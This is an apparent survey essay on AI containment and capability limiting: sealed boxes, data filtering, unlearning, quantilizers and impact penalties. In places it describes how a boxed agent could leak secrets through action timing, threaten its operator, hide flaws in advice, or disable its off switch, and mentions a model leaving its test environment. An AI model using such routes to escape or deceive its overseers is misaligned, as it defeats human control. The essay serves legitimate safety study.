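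The evidence for the assumption about memory is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and compared the number of variables in each task with the size of the smallest neural network that did well at it. Larger tasks generally needed larger networks. But this compares separate tasks with each other, while the assumption is about adding an outside world to a room the agent already has to model. They do not claim to have settled the matter.

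In the paper's proposed sealed room, the operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete shell, another near-vacuum and a second concrete shell that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure, including the operator. The paper suggests that a large company could afford to build it.

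The theorem holds only in the long run and doesn't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the early period would be safe too, because the agent would learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens long before it understood the outside world well enough to make plans for it. This is plausible for an agent that starts with no knowledge, but much less convincing for one built from a language model, which would know a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

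The agent also earns its reward by convincing the operator, who may be wrong. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) proposes two variants to address this. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards the agent for improving the operator's predictions about events that people can check later.

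### Hardware, hidden channels and people

None of these proofs covers the physical computer. Moon and Varshney leave hardware faults and operating system flaws to other safeguards, and the proof of the seL4 kernel also excludes hardware faults. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that let programs gain privileges they should not have had and went unnoticed for nearly ten years. A sandbox beneath the verified layer would limit the damage from a flaw in the framework's own software, but many sandboxes also rely on the Linux kernel.

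A proof also covers only the channels its authors thought to include. The PocketFlow model leaves out timing. Suppose an agent has legitimately read a file containing a 128-bit password. It could wait one second before a permitted action to signal a 0 and two seconds to signal a 1. Another program observing these pauses would have the password in about three minutes, and every action would have obeyed the rules. Cohen and colleagues tried to list every way information can cross space, and even considered whether the operator could send a message by blocking neutrinos, but their guarantee still depends on the list being complete.

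An operator can also cause harm outside the box by acting on what the agent said. In Cohen and colleagues' design, the agent gains nothing from harm that happens after the operator opens the door, but it also gains nothing from preventing that harm. It could even threaten to cause damage unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing once outside. This works against an open threat, but not against a convincing research proposal whose danger neither the operator nor the agent has considered.

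Moon and Varshney likewise exclude deception and persuasion from their guarantee. An agent permitted only to read code and write a report could recommend a repair with a hidden flaw, and if an engineer installed it, the agent would still have stayed within its limits. A proof that covered this case would need a formal model, which nobody has, of how the engineer responds to what she reads.

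## Limiting what a system knows and can do

A verified guard cannot stop an AI system from recommending a repair with a hidden flaw, because writing the recommendation breaks no rule. A system that had never learned to hide a flaw would be much less likely to do this. Capability limiting relies on that kind of ignorance or weakness.

Developers can limit a system in four ways. If the system advises locksmiths, they could limit its knowledge by keeping it from learning how bank vaults work. They could limit its skills so that it can explain a single lock but cannot plan a long series of steps. They could limit its computing power so that it spends only a few seconds on each question. Or they could limit access to licensed locksmiths. The first three limits weaken the system for everyone, whereas a limit on access leaves its abilities intact and depends on keeping the wrong people out. All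 four differ from quantilizers and impact measures, which restrain how hard a system pursues its goals or how much it changes its surroundings in the process.

### Too strong to be safe, too weak to be useful

Bostrom had doubts about stunting because a system weak enough to be safe may not be worth running, and a stronger one may get around its limits. He thought a superintelligence could learn a surprising amount just from the design of its own code and circuits.

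Limiting a system's abilities, or stunting it, works only if the system becomes useful at a lower level of ability than the level at which it becomes dangerous. Developers then have to keep its ability between those two levels. The gap is enormous for a program that sorts mail, but there may be none for one that designs new medicines, because knowing how molecules heal also means knowing a good deal about how they harm.

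But a system's ability can vary by subject. It could be excellent at designing medicines and know nothing about breaking into computers, so developers can look for a gap in one subject at a time. Most recent research on capability limits takes this approach.

An earlier paper, *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018), suggested limiting all of a general AI's abilities to human level or slightly below. The idea came partly from video games, whose designers make computer-controlled enemies miss their first shot so that the player has time to react.

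Trazzi and Yampolskiy would limit the machine's memory, processing speed and storage. They consider more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe, because that is nearly enough to hold the text of English Wikipedia. They would also slow its decisions to follow Hick's law, under which people take longer to choose as the information in the choice increases. Choosing among 1,024 options involves ten bits and choosing among eight involves three, so the machine would have to take roughly three times as long over the larger choice.

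Trazzi and Yampolskiy would then add human biases to the machine. They hope that the planning fallacy, which makes people too optimistic about their plans, would spoil any attempt at a takeover, and that the spotlight effect, which makes people overestimate how closely others are watching them, would keep the machine well behaved when nobody is looking. These are weak safeguards. Overoptimistic people have carried out successful coups. Confirmation bias, which they hope would strengthen a belief in helping people, would strengthen a harmful belief just as well.

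The storage limit also restricts a system less than it once did. A language model with 12 billion parameters fits into 6 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and models of that size can now write working versions of most textbook algorithms.

Trazzi and Yampolskiy acknowledge that their design assumes brain-like AI will come first, that such a heavily restricted machine may not be generally intelligent, and that nobody could use the design to build a safe superintelligence. Limiting a machine to human-level ability is therefore of little use to a developer who wants it to do things people can't.

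### Leaving knowledge out before training

A language model gets most of its knowledge from the text it is trained on, so its developers can try to keep it from learning about a subject by removing the relevant documents before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with biological facts that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons.

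Having a language model read every document would have taken too much computing power, so the researchers designed a filter with two stages. A simple program flagged documents with two or more specialist terms and let through the rest, which made up over 90 per cent of the collection. A small language model could then read the flagged documents and decide which to remove. The strictest version skipped this second stage and removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the main training documents. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

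The researchers then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no measurable decline.

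The main threat to such a safeguard is fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a small, chosen set of text. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its developers publish the parameters for download. Safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps, on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the material removed from their training data.

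This protection is weaker than it sounds. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining the text would be the harder part. The research materials they used had cost more than $200,000 to produce, and choosing truly dangerous material would require expert knowledge.

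Maiwald and colleagues also tried filtering on models that learn from protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and trained models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged. The effect grew with model size. On a test of predicting what mutations do, increasing model size improved the filtered models only about 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99 per cent as much for other proteins. However, further training on the missing sequences restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing time.

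More precise filtering gives stronger results. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed single words and phrases instead of whole documents. This method can remove one sentence about a disease from a news report about a war and keep the rest. The largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about a thirtieth.

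Rathi and Radford found that their word-by-word filtering made it easier to train a model to refuse medical questions, even though a model that knows no medicine might be expected to recognise them poorly. They think the model only had to tell familiar material from unfamiliar material, which is simpler than judging whether a request is harmful.

A filtered model can still use facts that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, and the filtered models did well when each question came with a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Adding a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material stopped the models from using the summaries. However, no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up the dangerous facts may not need the model to repeat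 them. This is true of a single fact, but it is less reassuring if the model can combine twenty papers into a plan that the person could not have worked out alone.

Filtering also seems to work better on facts than on tendencies. When other researchers removed insulting and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to help with harmful requests, from almost anywhere. A developer could therefore use filtering to keep a model ignorant of a particular technique, but not to make it trustworthy.

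### Taking knowledge out afterwards

Developers may discover that a model has a dangerous skill only after they have trained it. Training a new model from scratch would be very expensive, so they might prefer unlearning, which means adjusting the trained model to remove one skill or body of knowledge. To be reliable, the adjustment has to remove the skill, leave related skills intact and withstand attempts to restore what was removed.

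*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) found that none of the methods it tested met all three requirements. The tests used harmless subjects, such as geography and the programming language Perl, and models with up to 8 billion parameters. Two models trained to refuse questions about capital cities refused every one. But when the researchers listed possible answers and asked about each in turn, the models usually gave the right city the highest score if it was on the list. The models still had the knowledge, and the training had mainly changed how they responded to one form of question.

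Skills were also hard to remove cleanly. Changing many layers of a model at once often damaged its ability in another programming language before its ability in Perl had fallen far enough. Changing a single layer did less damage, but as few as eight training examples restored at least half of the lost ability. Rathi and Radford found that undoing a leading unlearning method took about a thirteenth as much text as undoing their filtering. A filtered model has to learn the material from the beginning, whereas unlearning may leave knowledge in the model that a little training can bring back.

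### Working out what is missing

Language models can already infer some of what their developers have withheld. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes training a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various well-known ones. No training document named the city, but the model could identify it as Paris and answer further questions about it. The distances are enough to locate the city because each one places it on a circle around a known city, and a few such circles meet at only one point. Other models in the study used individual coin tosses to infer whether a coin was biased, and pairs of inputs and outputs to identify a mathematical function.

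A filter that removes every document about a secret may therefore leave enough clues to reconstruct it. A filter may also miss some documents. If a collection contains 100,000 relevant documents and a filter catches 99 per cent, 1,000 remain. Rathi and Radford recall that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French even though its developers had trained it on English documents, because a few of those documents quoted French phrases.

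*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a much larger example of withheld knowledge, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on English text from before 1931 to exclude knowledge of later events. Some later text slipped through, so the model still learned some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is harder than filtering by date, because documents often have a printed date but seldom a label saying that they would help to build a weapon.

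The same model gives some idea of how far general ability can make up for missing knowledge. Levine and colleagues showed it a few programs in Python, a language invented about sixty years after its training text ends, and asked it to write new ones. It sometimes succeeded, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one case, they gave it a function that shifts each letter of a message forward by five places, and it changed a plus sign to a minus sign to write the function that shifts them back. Larger models of this kind are slowly improving at the task.

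In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested reinvention more systematically. They used unlearning to suppress 20 famous algorithms, one at a time, in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They then gave the models problems that called for the missing algorithm. For 9 of the 20 algorithms, no model succeeded without hints, even with 128 attempts each. The algorithms the models did recover mostly had simpler structures.

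With step-by-step hints, though, two of the three models recovered all 20 algorithms at least once. One of the nine was Strassen's algorithm, a fast way of multiplying tables of numbers, which the largest model recovered in 88 per cent of attempts when given detailed hints. So the models could still write the programs and lacked only the idea, which somebody could supply in a paragraph. The unlearning may also have been incomplete, in which case the models reinvented less than the results suggest.

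However, these are small models, and the leading models now find mathematical results that no person had found before. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless training data. The answer probably depends on the kind of knowledge. Withholding the combination of a safe may work even against a superintelligence, because no amount of intelligence will reveal a random combination if nobody has left a clue. But hiding how the lock works will stop only a system that is a poor engineer, because a good enough one could deduce it from the way such locks are made.

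### An AI that knows nothing about people

Knowledge of human beings may be the most important knowledge to withhold from a system to prevent it from manipulating people. *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that safety researchers should put more effort into advanced systems that do not model people's preferences, approval or ways of thinking. This approach is the opposite of value learning, in that the system is safer because it does not know what people want.

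Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of an AI that designs public transport for a new city, where experts examine each design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about engineering and nothing about the experts, a design that looks good to them probably is good. If it has also learned what impresses experts, a bad design may look just as convincing.

The size of the effect depends on how often the experts approve bad designs. Suppose 30 of every 100 designs are good, and the experts approve 27 of those. Suppose they also approve a tenth of the bad designs if the AI knows nothing about the experts, but four-fifths if it has learned to impress them.

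| | AI without a model of the experts | AI with a model of the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs approved | 27 | 27 |
| Bad designs approved | 7 | 56 |
| Share of approved designs that are good | 79% | 33% |

Ignorance does not completely remove the problem. If the experts find a strange design, the developers will probably adjust the AI and try again, and over many rounds they may end up selecting an AI whose faults the experts cannot see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection pressure is much weaker than pressure acting throughout the AI's own search, because it acts only when someone rejects a design.

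They also expect programming mistakes to do less damage. If the code has a plus sign where there should be a minus, an AI that tries to solve puzzles will fail at them, but one that tries to satisfy human preferences would aim for whatever people most want to avoid. An AI that knows nothing about people would also find it harder to hide its activities from them or to guess which security precautions they had overlooked.

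Withholding knowledge of what people want has severe drawbacks. The AI cannot check its plans against their wishes, so somebody has to state every wish that matters in terms the AI can use. For example, the developers of the transport system could give the AI a list of journeys and ask it to minimise total travelling time within a budget. If nobody remembered that passengers dislike walking through long, empty tunnels at night, the design might be full of such tunnels.

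Keeping a system ignorant of people also makes it difficult to supervise closely. When people watch how a system reasons and reward the reasoning they like, it learns about them, because learning what they like helps it get more reward. To keep it ignorant, developers would have to give up this form of oversight, which might make it safer than ignorance would.

Even the task can reveal something about the people who set it. Kumar and Garrabrant note that abstract puzzles carry traces of their designers, and a transport network is obviously meant for people. They suggest training in computer-generated virtual worlds instead of on human text and video. This is hardly workable for a language model, because removing everything that reveals something about people would leave very little text to learn from. The idea suits a system that proves theorems or designs materials far better than one that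 has to work among people.

### Tools and agents

Developers can also limit the scope of a system's work. A tool AI answers a question or makes a calculation and then stops, and people decide what to do with the result. An agent pursues a goal through many steps of its own, such as searching for flights, comparing them and buying a ticket. A tool has fewer opportunities to do harm, and it doesn't need a lasting goal that might conflict with its owner's.

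The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that a collection of tools could do everything people want from a general AI. In his model of AI services, a company that wanted a bridge might use one system to survey the river, a second to propose designs and a third to check them for faults. Each would have a fixed task, a budget and an end point. Some services could develop new ones when needed, so the collection would be general even though no single service was.

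Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools because they will be more profitable and more intelligent. If a job takes 300 steps and a person needs a minute to approve each, a company can save five hours by letting the system act by itself. An agent can also choose which experiment to run or which page to read next, so it can learn more from the same effort than a system that relies on people to bring it data.

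A tool's advice may also lead its owner to turn it into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical owner who asks a tool for the best plan to reach some goal with the available resources. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be the most powerful of them. A hospital manager who asked how best to shorten waiting lists, for example, might be told to put the AI in charge of appointments. The tool would not need to want power to give this advice, only to answer the question correctly.

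The economic part of Branwen's argument has held up well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that AI companies are building agents because customers want them. It also gives examples of models taking initiative, such as one that got out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

The argument about intelligence is less certain. One reply is that a language model gets most of its ability from learning to predict a fixed body of text, which is a tool's task, and that the part of training that turns it into an agent is comparatively small. If so, tools need not be much less intelligent than agents. But anyone with a powerful tool would then need comparatively little work to turn it into a powerful agent.

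Drexler accepts that concerns about agents are important. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as writing that their importance is "assumed, not debated". The same piece argues that the danger is not unique to tools, since anyone who knew how to build a safe general AI could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous one. This is a fair defence of research on tools, but it leaves open whether a world full of tools would stay that way, and a developer can vouch only for its own products.

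### Deciding who may use a skill

Some skills are too useful to remove from a model. Vaccine researchers need to know about viruses, and people who protect computer networks need to know how others attack them. A developer that keeps its model on its own computers can limit access instead, offering the full model to vetted users and a weaker one to everyone else.

Training a separate model for each group would be very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a way to get the same effect from a single model. They add a small removable module for each sensitive subject to many of the model's layers, alongside a large core. If *h* is the input to one of these layers, its output is

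core(*h*) + Σ *m*<sub>i</sub> × module<sub>i</sub>(*h*),

where *m*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the module for subject *i* is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the model trains on text about viruses, the training always adjusts the virus module but adjusts the core only part of the time. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore collects in the module, and switching the module off removes it.

Roland and colleagues tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. One model with switchable modules performed much like five models trained separately on filtered text, and took about a fifth of the training compute. A hospital laboratory could have the virology module on and the cybersecurity module off. The removed knowledge was also harder to restore than after unlearning, but the researchers used only a small amount of text to try to restore it, and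 they expect that more would bring some of it back.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement that uses the main weakness of filtering. A developer could train a model without the sensitive facts and connect it to a database of them only when a trusted person is using it. Both arrangements fail if the wrong person gains access to the modules or the database, so they need good security and a reliable way to decide whom to trust.

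Developers can also release a model in stages. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the largest in November while watching for misuse. If something goes wrong at any stage, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall an open-weight model because people will already have copied it.

### When other developers do not hold back

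A limit constrains only the developers who adopt it. If one company removes a dangerous skill from its AI and its competitors do not, people who want that skill can use a competitor's AI, and the careful company may also lose customers. This competition objection applies to every strategy that makes an AI less capable.

The gap between closed and open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long one company's restraint can delay public access to a capability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). If a leading company had kept a new hacking skill out of a model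 released in January, and its rivals had not, anyone could probably have downloaded a model with that skill by August.

Both figures are measured from the release of closed models, so a company well ahead of its rivals might gain more time by keeping a model to itself. Closed rivals, though, could offer the same skill long before an open-weight model does. Even six months can be valuable if people use the time well, for example to find and repair the flaws that the skill would exploit. But a delay of this length does little against a danger that nobody yet knows how to fix.

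A company can also withdraw limits it has set voluntarily, and competition can push it to do so. In 2023, Anthropic promised that it would not start training a model without first being able to guarantee sufficient safeguards. Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution* reports that the company dropped this central pledge of its Responsible Scaling Policy in early 2026 and announced a revised version. Critics thought the company had put competition ahead of principle. A common defence of such decisions is that if the most careful company stops, less careful ones will take the lead.

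Companies face more pressure to drop a limit the more it costs them, so competition is a strong objection to broad limits and a much weaker one to some narrow limits. Stopping all training could put a company out of business, and selling only tools would mean giving up the market for agents. Removing facts about biological weapons costs very little, because filtering takes less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training and few customers would miss the facts. Hacking skills are harder to give up because they overlap with ordinary programming, which many customers pay for.

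Agreement among developers could make even costly limits last longer. Suppose ten developers can build a model with some dangerous skill, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of releasing it within a year. The chance that none of them releases it is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent. If an agreement with effective penalties cut each developer's chance to 2 per cent, this would rise to 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 82 per cent. Developers of open-weight models benefit from the published methods and outputs of the leading models, and they need large numbers of advanced chips. If the leading companies and the countries that make the chips agreed to restrict these, open-weight models would probably fall further behind the leading models than the present few months.

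Most proposals for such an agreement rely on a compute cap, a limit on the number of operations that anyone may use to train a model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The models in *Deep Ignorance*, with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, took about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup>. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which brings extra duties but not a ban. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute went further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They proposed that the United States and China lead a coalition that would restrict the size of training runs and check compliance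 by tracking AI chips.

Chips are easier to monitor than knowledge, because few factories can make the best ones and large data centres use a lot of electricity. An H100 chip might perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful training operations a second. Reaching a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations would then take 1,000 chips about a month, or 100 chips nearly ten months. Inspectors would therefore have to track quite small collections of chips, not just the largest data centres.

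A fixed cap also weakens as training methods improve. If researchers halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, after five years a developer can stay within the cap and achieve what would once have taken 32 times as much computing power. An agreement would have to lower the cap over time or restrict research into better methods, and research would be much harder for governments to monitor than chips.

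A cap on training would not protect the other limits either. Restoring the lost ability of Maiwald and colleagues' largest model took at most 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, about 40,000 times fewer than a cap of 10<sup>24</sup> would allow. A treaty could delay more capable models, but it could not stop people from retraining models they have already downloaded.

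## Limiting goals, effort and side effects

Filtering training data and capping computing power make an AI system weaker. Other proposals leave its abilities intact and restrict how hard it pursues a goal, how much it changes its surroundings in the process, or what kind of goal it has. A trading program, for example, might be able to crash a market but have little incentive to do so. Bostrom would class most of these methods as motivation selection, because they shape what a system pursues. They also resemble capability limiting, because designers can apply them to many tasks without describing what people value.

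### Picking from the best ordinary actions

If an AI system is told only to make money on the stock market and looks for the most profitable plan, it may find one that causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a safer design called a quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction of ordinary actions instead of seeking the single best one.

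*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines a quantilizer exactly. The designers choose a fraction *q* and a base distribution *D*, which might give each plan the probability that a human trader would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the plans by expected profit and keeps the top ones that together have a probability of *q* under *D*. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to their probabilities under *D*. With *q* = 1, it imitates the traders. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it comes closer to choosing the most profitable plan that any trader might try.

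This puts a ceiling on harm. The probabilities of the plans that the quantilizer keeps add up to *q*, so it has to divide each by *q* to make them add up to 1. Every other plan gets a probability of zero. The probability *Q*(*a*) that the quantilizer chooses plan *a* is therefore never more than *D*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) is the harm that plan *a* does, and harm is never negative, then

Σ *Q*(*a*) × *h*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) × Σ *D*(*a*) × *h*(*a*).

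In words, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the ordinary behaviour it draws from.

Suppose that one in a million of the traders' plans would cause a crash, and that *q* is 0.01. The quantilizer then has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a crash. The risk gets that high only if every crash-causing plan ranks in the top 1 per cent. If such plans are spread evenly through the ranking, the risk stays at one in a million. A maximiser has no such limit, because it always chooses the most profitable plan, even if that plan causes a crash.

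The designers don't have to list the harms they fear, because the same ceiling applies to all of them. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that keep expected harm this low. A system that only has to do "well enough" could meet its target by building a maximiser to do the job, and the summary also describes how quantilizers might avoid this weakness. Hardly any trader would build a maximiser, so a quantilizer would rarely do so.

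### When the ceiling is too high

The bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare enough in the base distribution. If ordinary traders caused a crash one time in a hundred, the ceiling for *q* = 0.01 would be 100 per cent, which is no protection. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, but raises the question of where a trusted heap would come from. Records of human behaviour are an obvious source, but they are much less useful for tasks nobody has managed. If no ordinary plan would cure a disease, the top 1 per cent of ordinary plans won't either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilizers among other decision-makers, so designers would also need a base distribution in which attempts to gain power are rare.

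Repeated use also raises the risk. A quantilizer that made 10,000 separate decisions, each with a one in 10,000 chance of causing a crash, would have a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one. Ordinary traders making the same number of decisions would have about a 1 per cent chance.

The danger grows much faster if harm comes from a series of steps. Suppose a crash requires three unusual trades in a row, and traders make each one one time in a hundred, so they cause a crash one time in a million. A quantilizer that uses *q* = 0.01 for each trade could make each one up to 100 times as likely, so a crash could become certain. If it instead ranks whole three-trade plans and draws once from the top 1 per cent, the chance of a crash is again at most one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizing to long sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute the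 resulting strategy, assuming the expected harm from the reference behaviour is limited.

Carey examined another condition for the guarantee, that the score leaves out harms but not unlimited benefits. If the score can underrate good actions as badly as it overrates bad ones, either plain imitation or full optimisation offers a better guarantee.

He also tested quantilizers in three simple games, giving each system a misleading score. In a pinball game, for instance, a maximiser could score points for ever by trapping the ball between two bumpers, instead of playing normally as the designer wanted. The quantilizers learned from recordings of people playing. They did better than the maximisers at what the designer wanted in all three games, but clearly beat plain imitation in only one. In pinball, the only game to which the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

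Language-model developers already use a closely related method called best-of-*N* sampling, in which a model writes *N* answers and a scoring program picks the highest-rated one. An answer can be picked only if the model writes it at least once, so no answer becomes more than *N* times as likely as it would be in a single sample. This is the quantilizer's bound with *N* in place of 1/*q*. *Explained simply quantilizers* describes a version closer to quantilization, which picks at random from the best of the *N* samples.

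The bound does little against common faults, as best-of-*N* sampling shows. This method generates *N* answers and picks the one with the highest score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) explains that it keeps a model close to its original behaviour unless *N* grows exponentially. The method still suffers from reward hacking, in which an answer gets a high score without being good. If one answer in a hundred contains a mistake that the scoring program overrates, a batch of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of including such an answer, which will probably be chosen. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), best-of-*N* becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a limit on how far the model may drift from its starting point. Such limits therefore probably have the same weakness.

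Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) doubts that optimising less hard will be worthwhile, because it makes a system worse at planning in general. The paper is more positive about reducing how far ahead a system plans. Suppose a coding agent writes tests and then a program that has to pass them. If training rewards it for the final result, it can gain by writing easy tests. Under short-sighted training, an overseer judges the tests when the agent writes them, and later success doesn't affect that judgement, so the agent has no reason to make them easy. However, this comes close to value learning, because the agent learns from a person's approval.

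### A price on side effects

A quantilizer limits side effects only indirectly, by staying close to ordinary behaviour. An impact measure directly penalises a system for how much its actions change the world or its own power over it. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes a penalty called attainable utility preservation. It assumes that designers will often give a robot a slightly wrong goal and correct it later, which is too late if the robot has already broken something valuable. The robot should therefore keep its ability to achieve other goals, since one of them may turn out to be the right one.

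The designers give the robot a main reward *R* and several auxiliary goals. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) measures how well the robot could still achieve that goal after taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The robot then maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ |*Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, *a*) − *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅)| / Σ *Q*<sub>i</sub>(*s*, ∅).

The first sum is the penalty, which adds up how much the action changes the robot's ability to achieve each auxiliary goal. The second sum scales the penalty so that the size of the numbers doesn't matter. The designers set *λ* higher if they want a more cautious robot.

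Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The direct route is faster but breaks the vase.

| | Do nothing | Go through the vase | Go round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to carry the vase to the kitchen | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ability to reach the window | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Ability to keep the floor clean | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Penalty | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Reward for the delivery | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
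| Reward minus scaled penalty, with *λ* = 0.67 | 0 | 0.665 | 0.778 |

The scale is 30, so breaking the vase lowers the robot's score by 0.67 × 15/30, or 0.335, and the robot takes the detour. With *λ* = 0.2, the direct route would score 0.9 and the detour 0.793, so the robot would break the vase. The two routes score the same when *λ* is about 0.43.

The auxiliary goals in this example relate to vases and floors, but Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random, and the method still worked in small simulated worlds. They normally used 30 goals, but five were enough. Breaking or blocking something tends to interfere with many goals at once, so the method can detect the damage even with arbitrary goals.

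They tested several versions on five tasks. A robot without the penalty pushed a crate into a corner for good, bumped into a person and disabled its off switch. The full method avoided these side effects and passed the other two tests as well. Small changes to the design caused failures:

- A version that penalised only losses of ability disabled the off switch. Doing so left it more able to achieve its goals than being shut down would have, so it paid no penalty. The full method penalises gains as well.
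- A version that compared the world with how it would have been if the robot had never acted rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and put the vase back to be destroyed. The full method makes a new comparison with doing nothing at every step.
- A version that looked only one step ahead also failed the off-switch test, because the shutdown came later. The full method used a model of the world to look nine steps ahead.

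*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) traces the main unsolved problems with impact measures to design choices like these. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) extends the penalty to language-model agents. It uses scores from weaker overseers and adjusts *λ* according to how often harm occurs.

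The main objection is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is harmful, because harm depends on what people care about. A household robot that reads its owner's diary leaves its own abilities almost unchanged, so it receives almost no penalty. A robot that repairs a broken lift gains access to every floor, so it receives a large penalty even though everybody in the building is pleased. Designers could add an auxiliary goal that reading the diary would damage, but they would first have to know that people mind. Turner and colleagues are right that their method can prevent some side effects that nobody has specified. However, it works best for harms that also reduce the robot's abilities, such as breaking equipment, and those are only some of the harms that matter to people.

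### Prediction without goals

A system with no goals of its own would have no reason to put in too much effort or cause side effects. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Its world model generates theories that could explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Scientists could use the system for research, including on how to build safer AI. Developers could also use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. Like the tool AIs that Branwen criticised, it leaves decisions to people or other software.

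Language models learn from text by people who have goals, and they may pick up those goals by imitation. In the mathematical paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by labelling the training data. As *AI Safety* (2026) explains, a company's statement that its product is safe would enter the data as evidence that the company made the statement. The predictor would separately estimate whether the product is safe.

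The other safeguard is to score the predictor during training only on how well it explains a fixed set of data, and never on what happens after people read its answers. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with older plans to box a superintelligence that already has goals. They box the predictor during training so that it is unlikely to develop goals.

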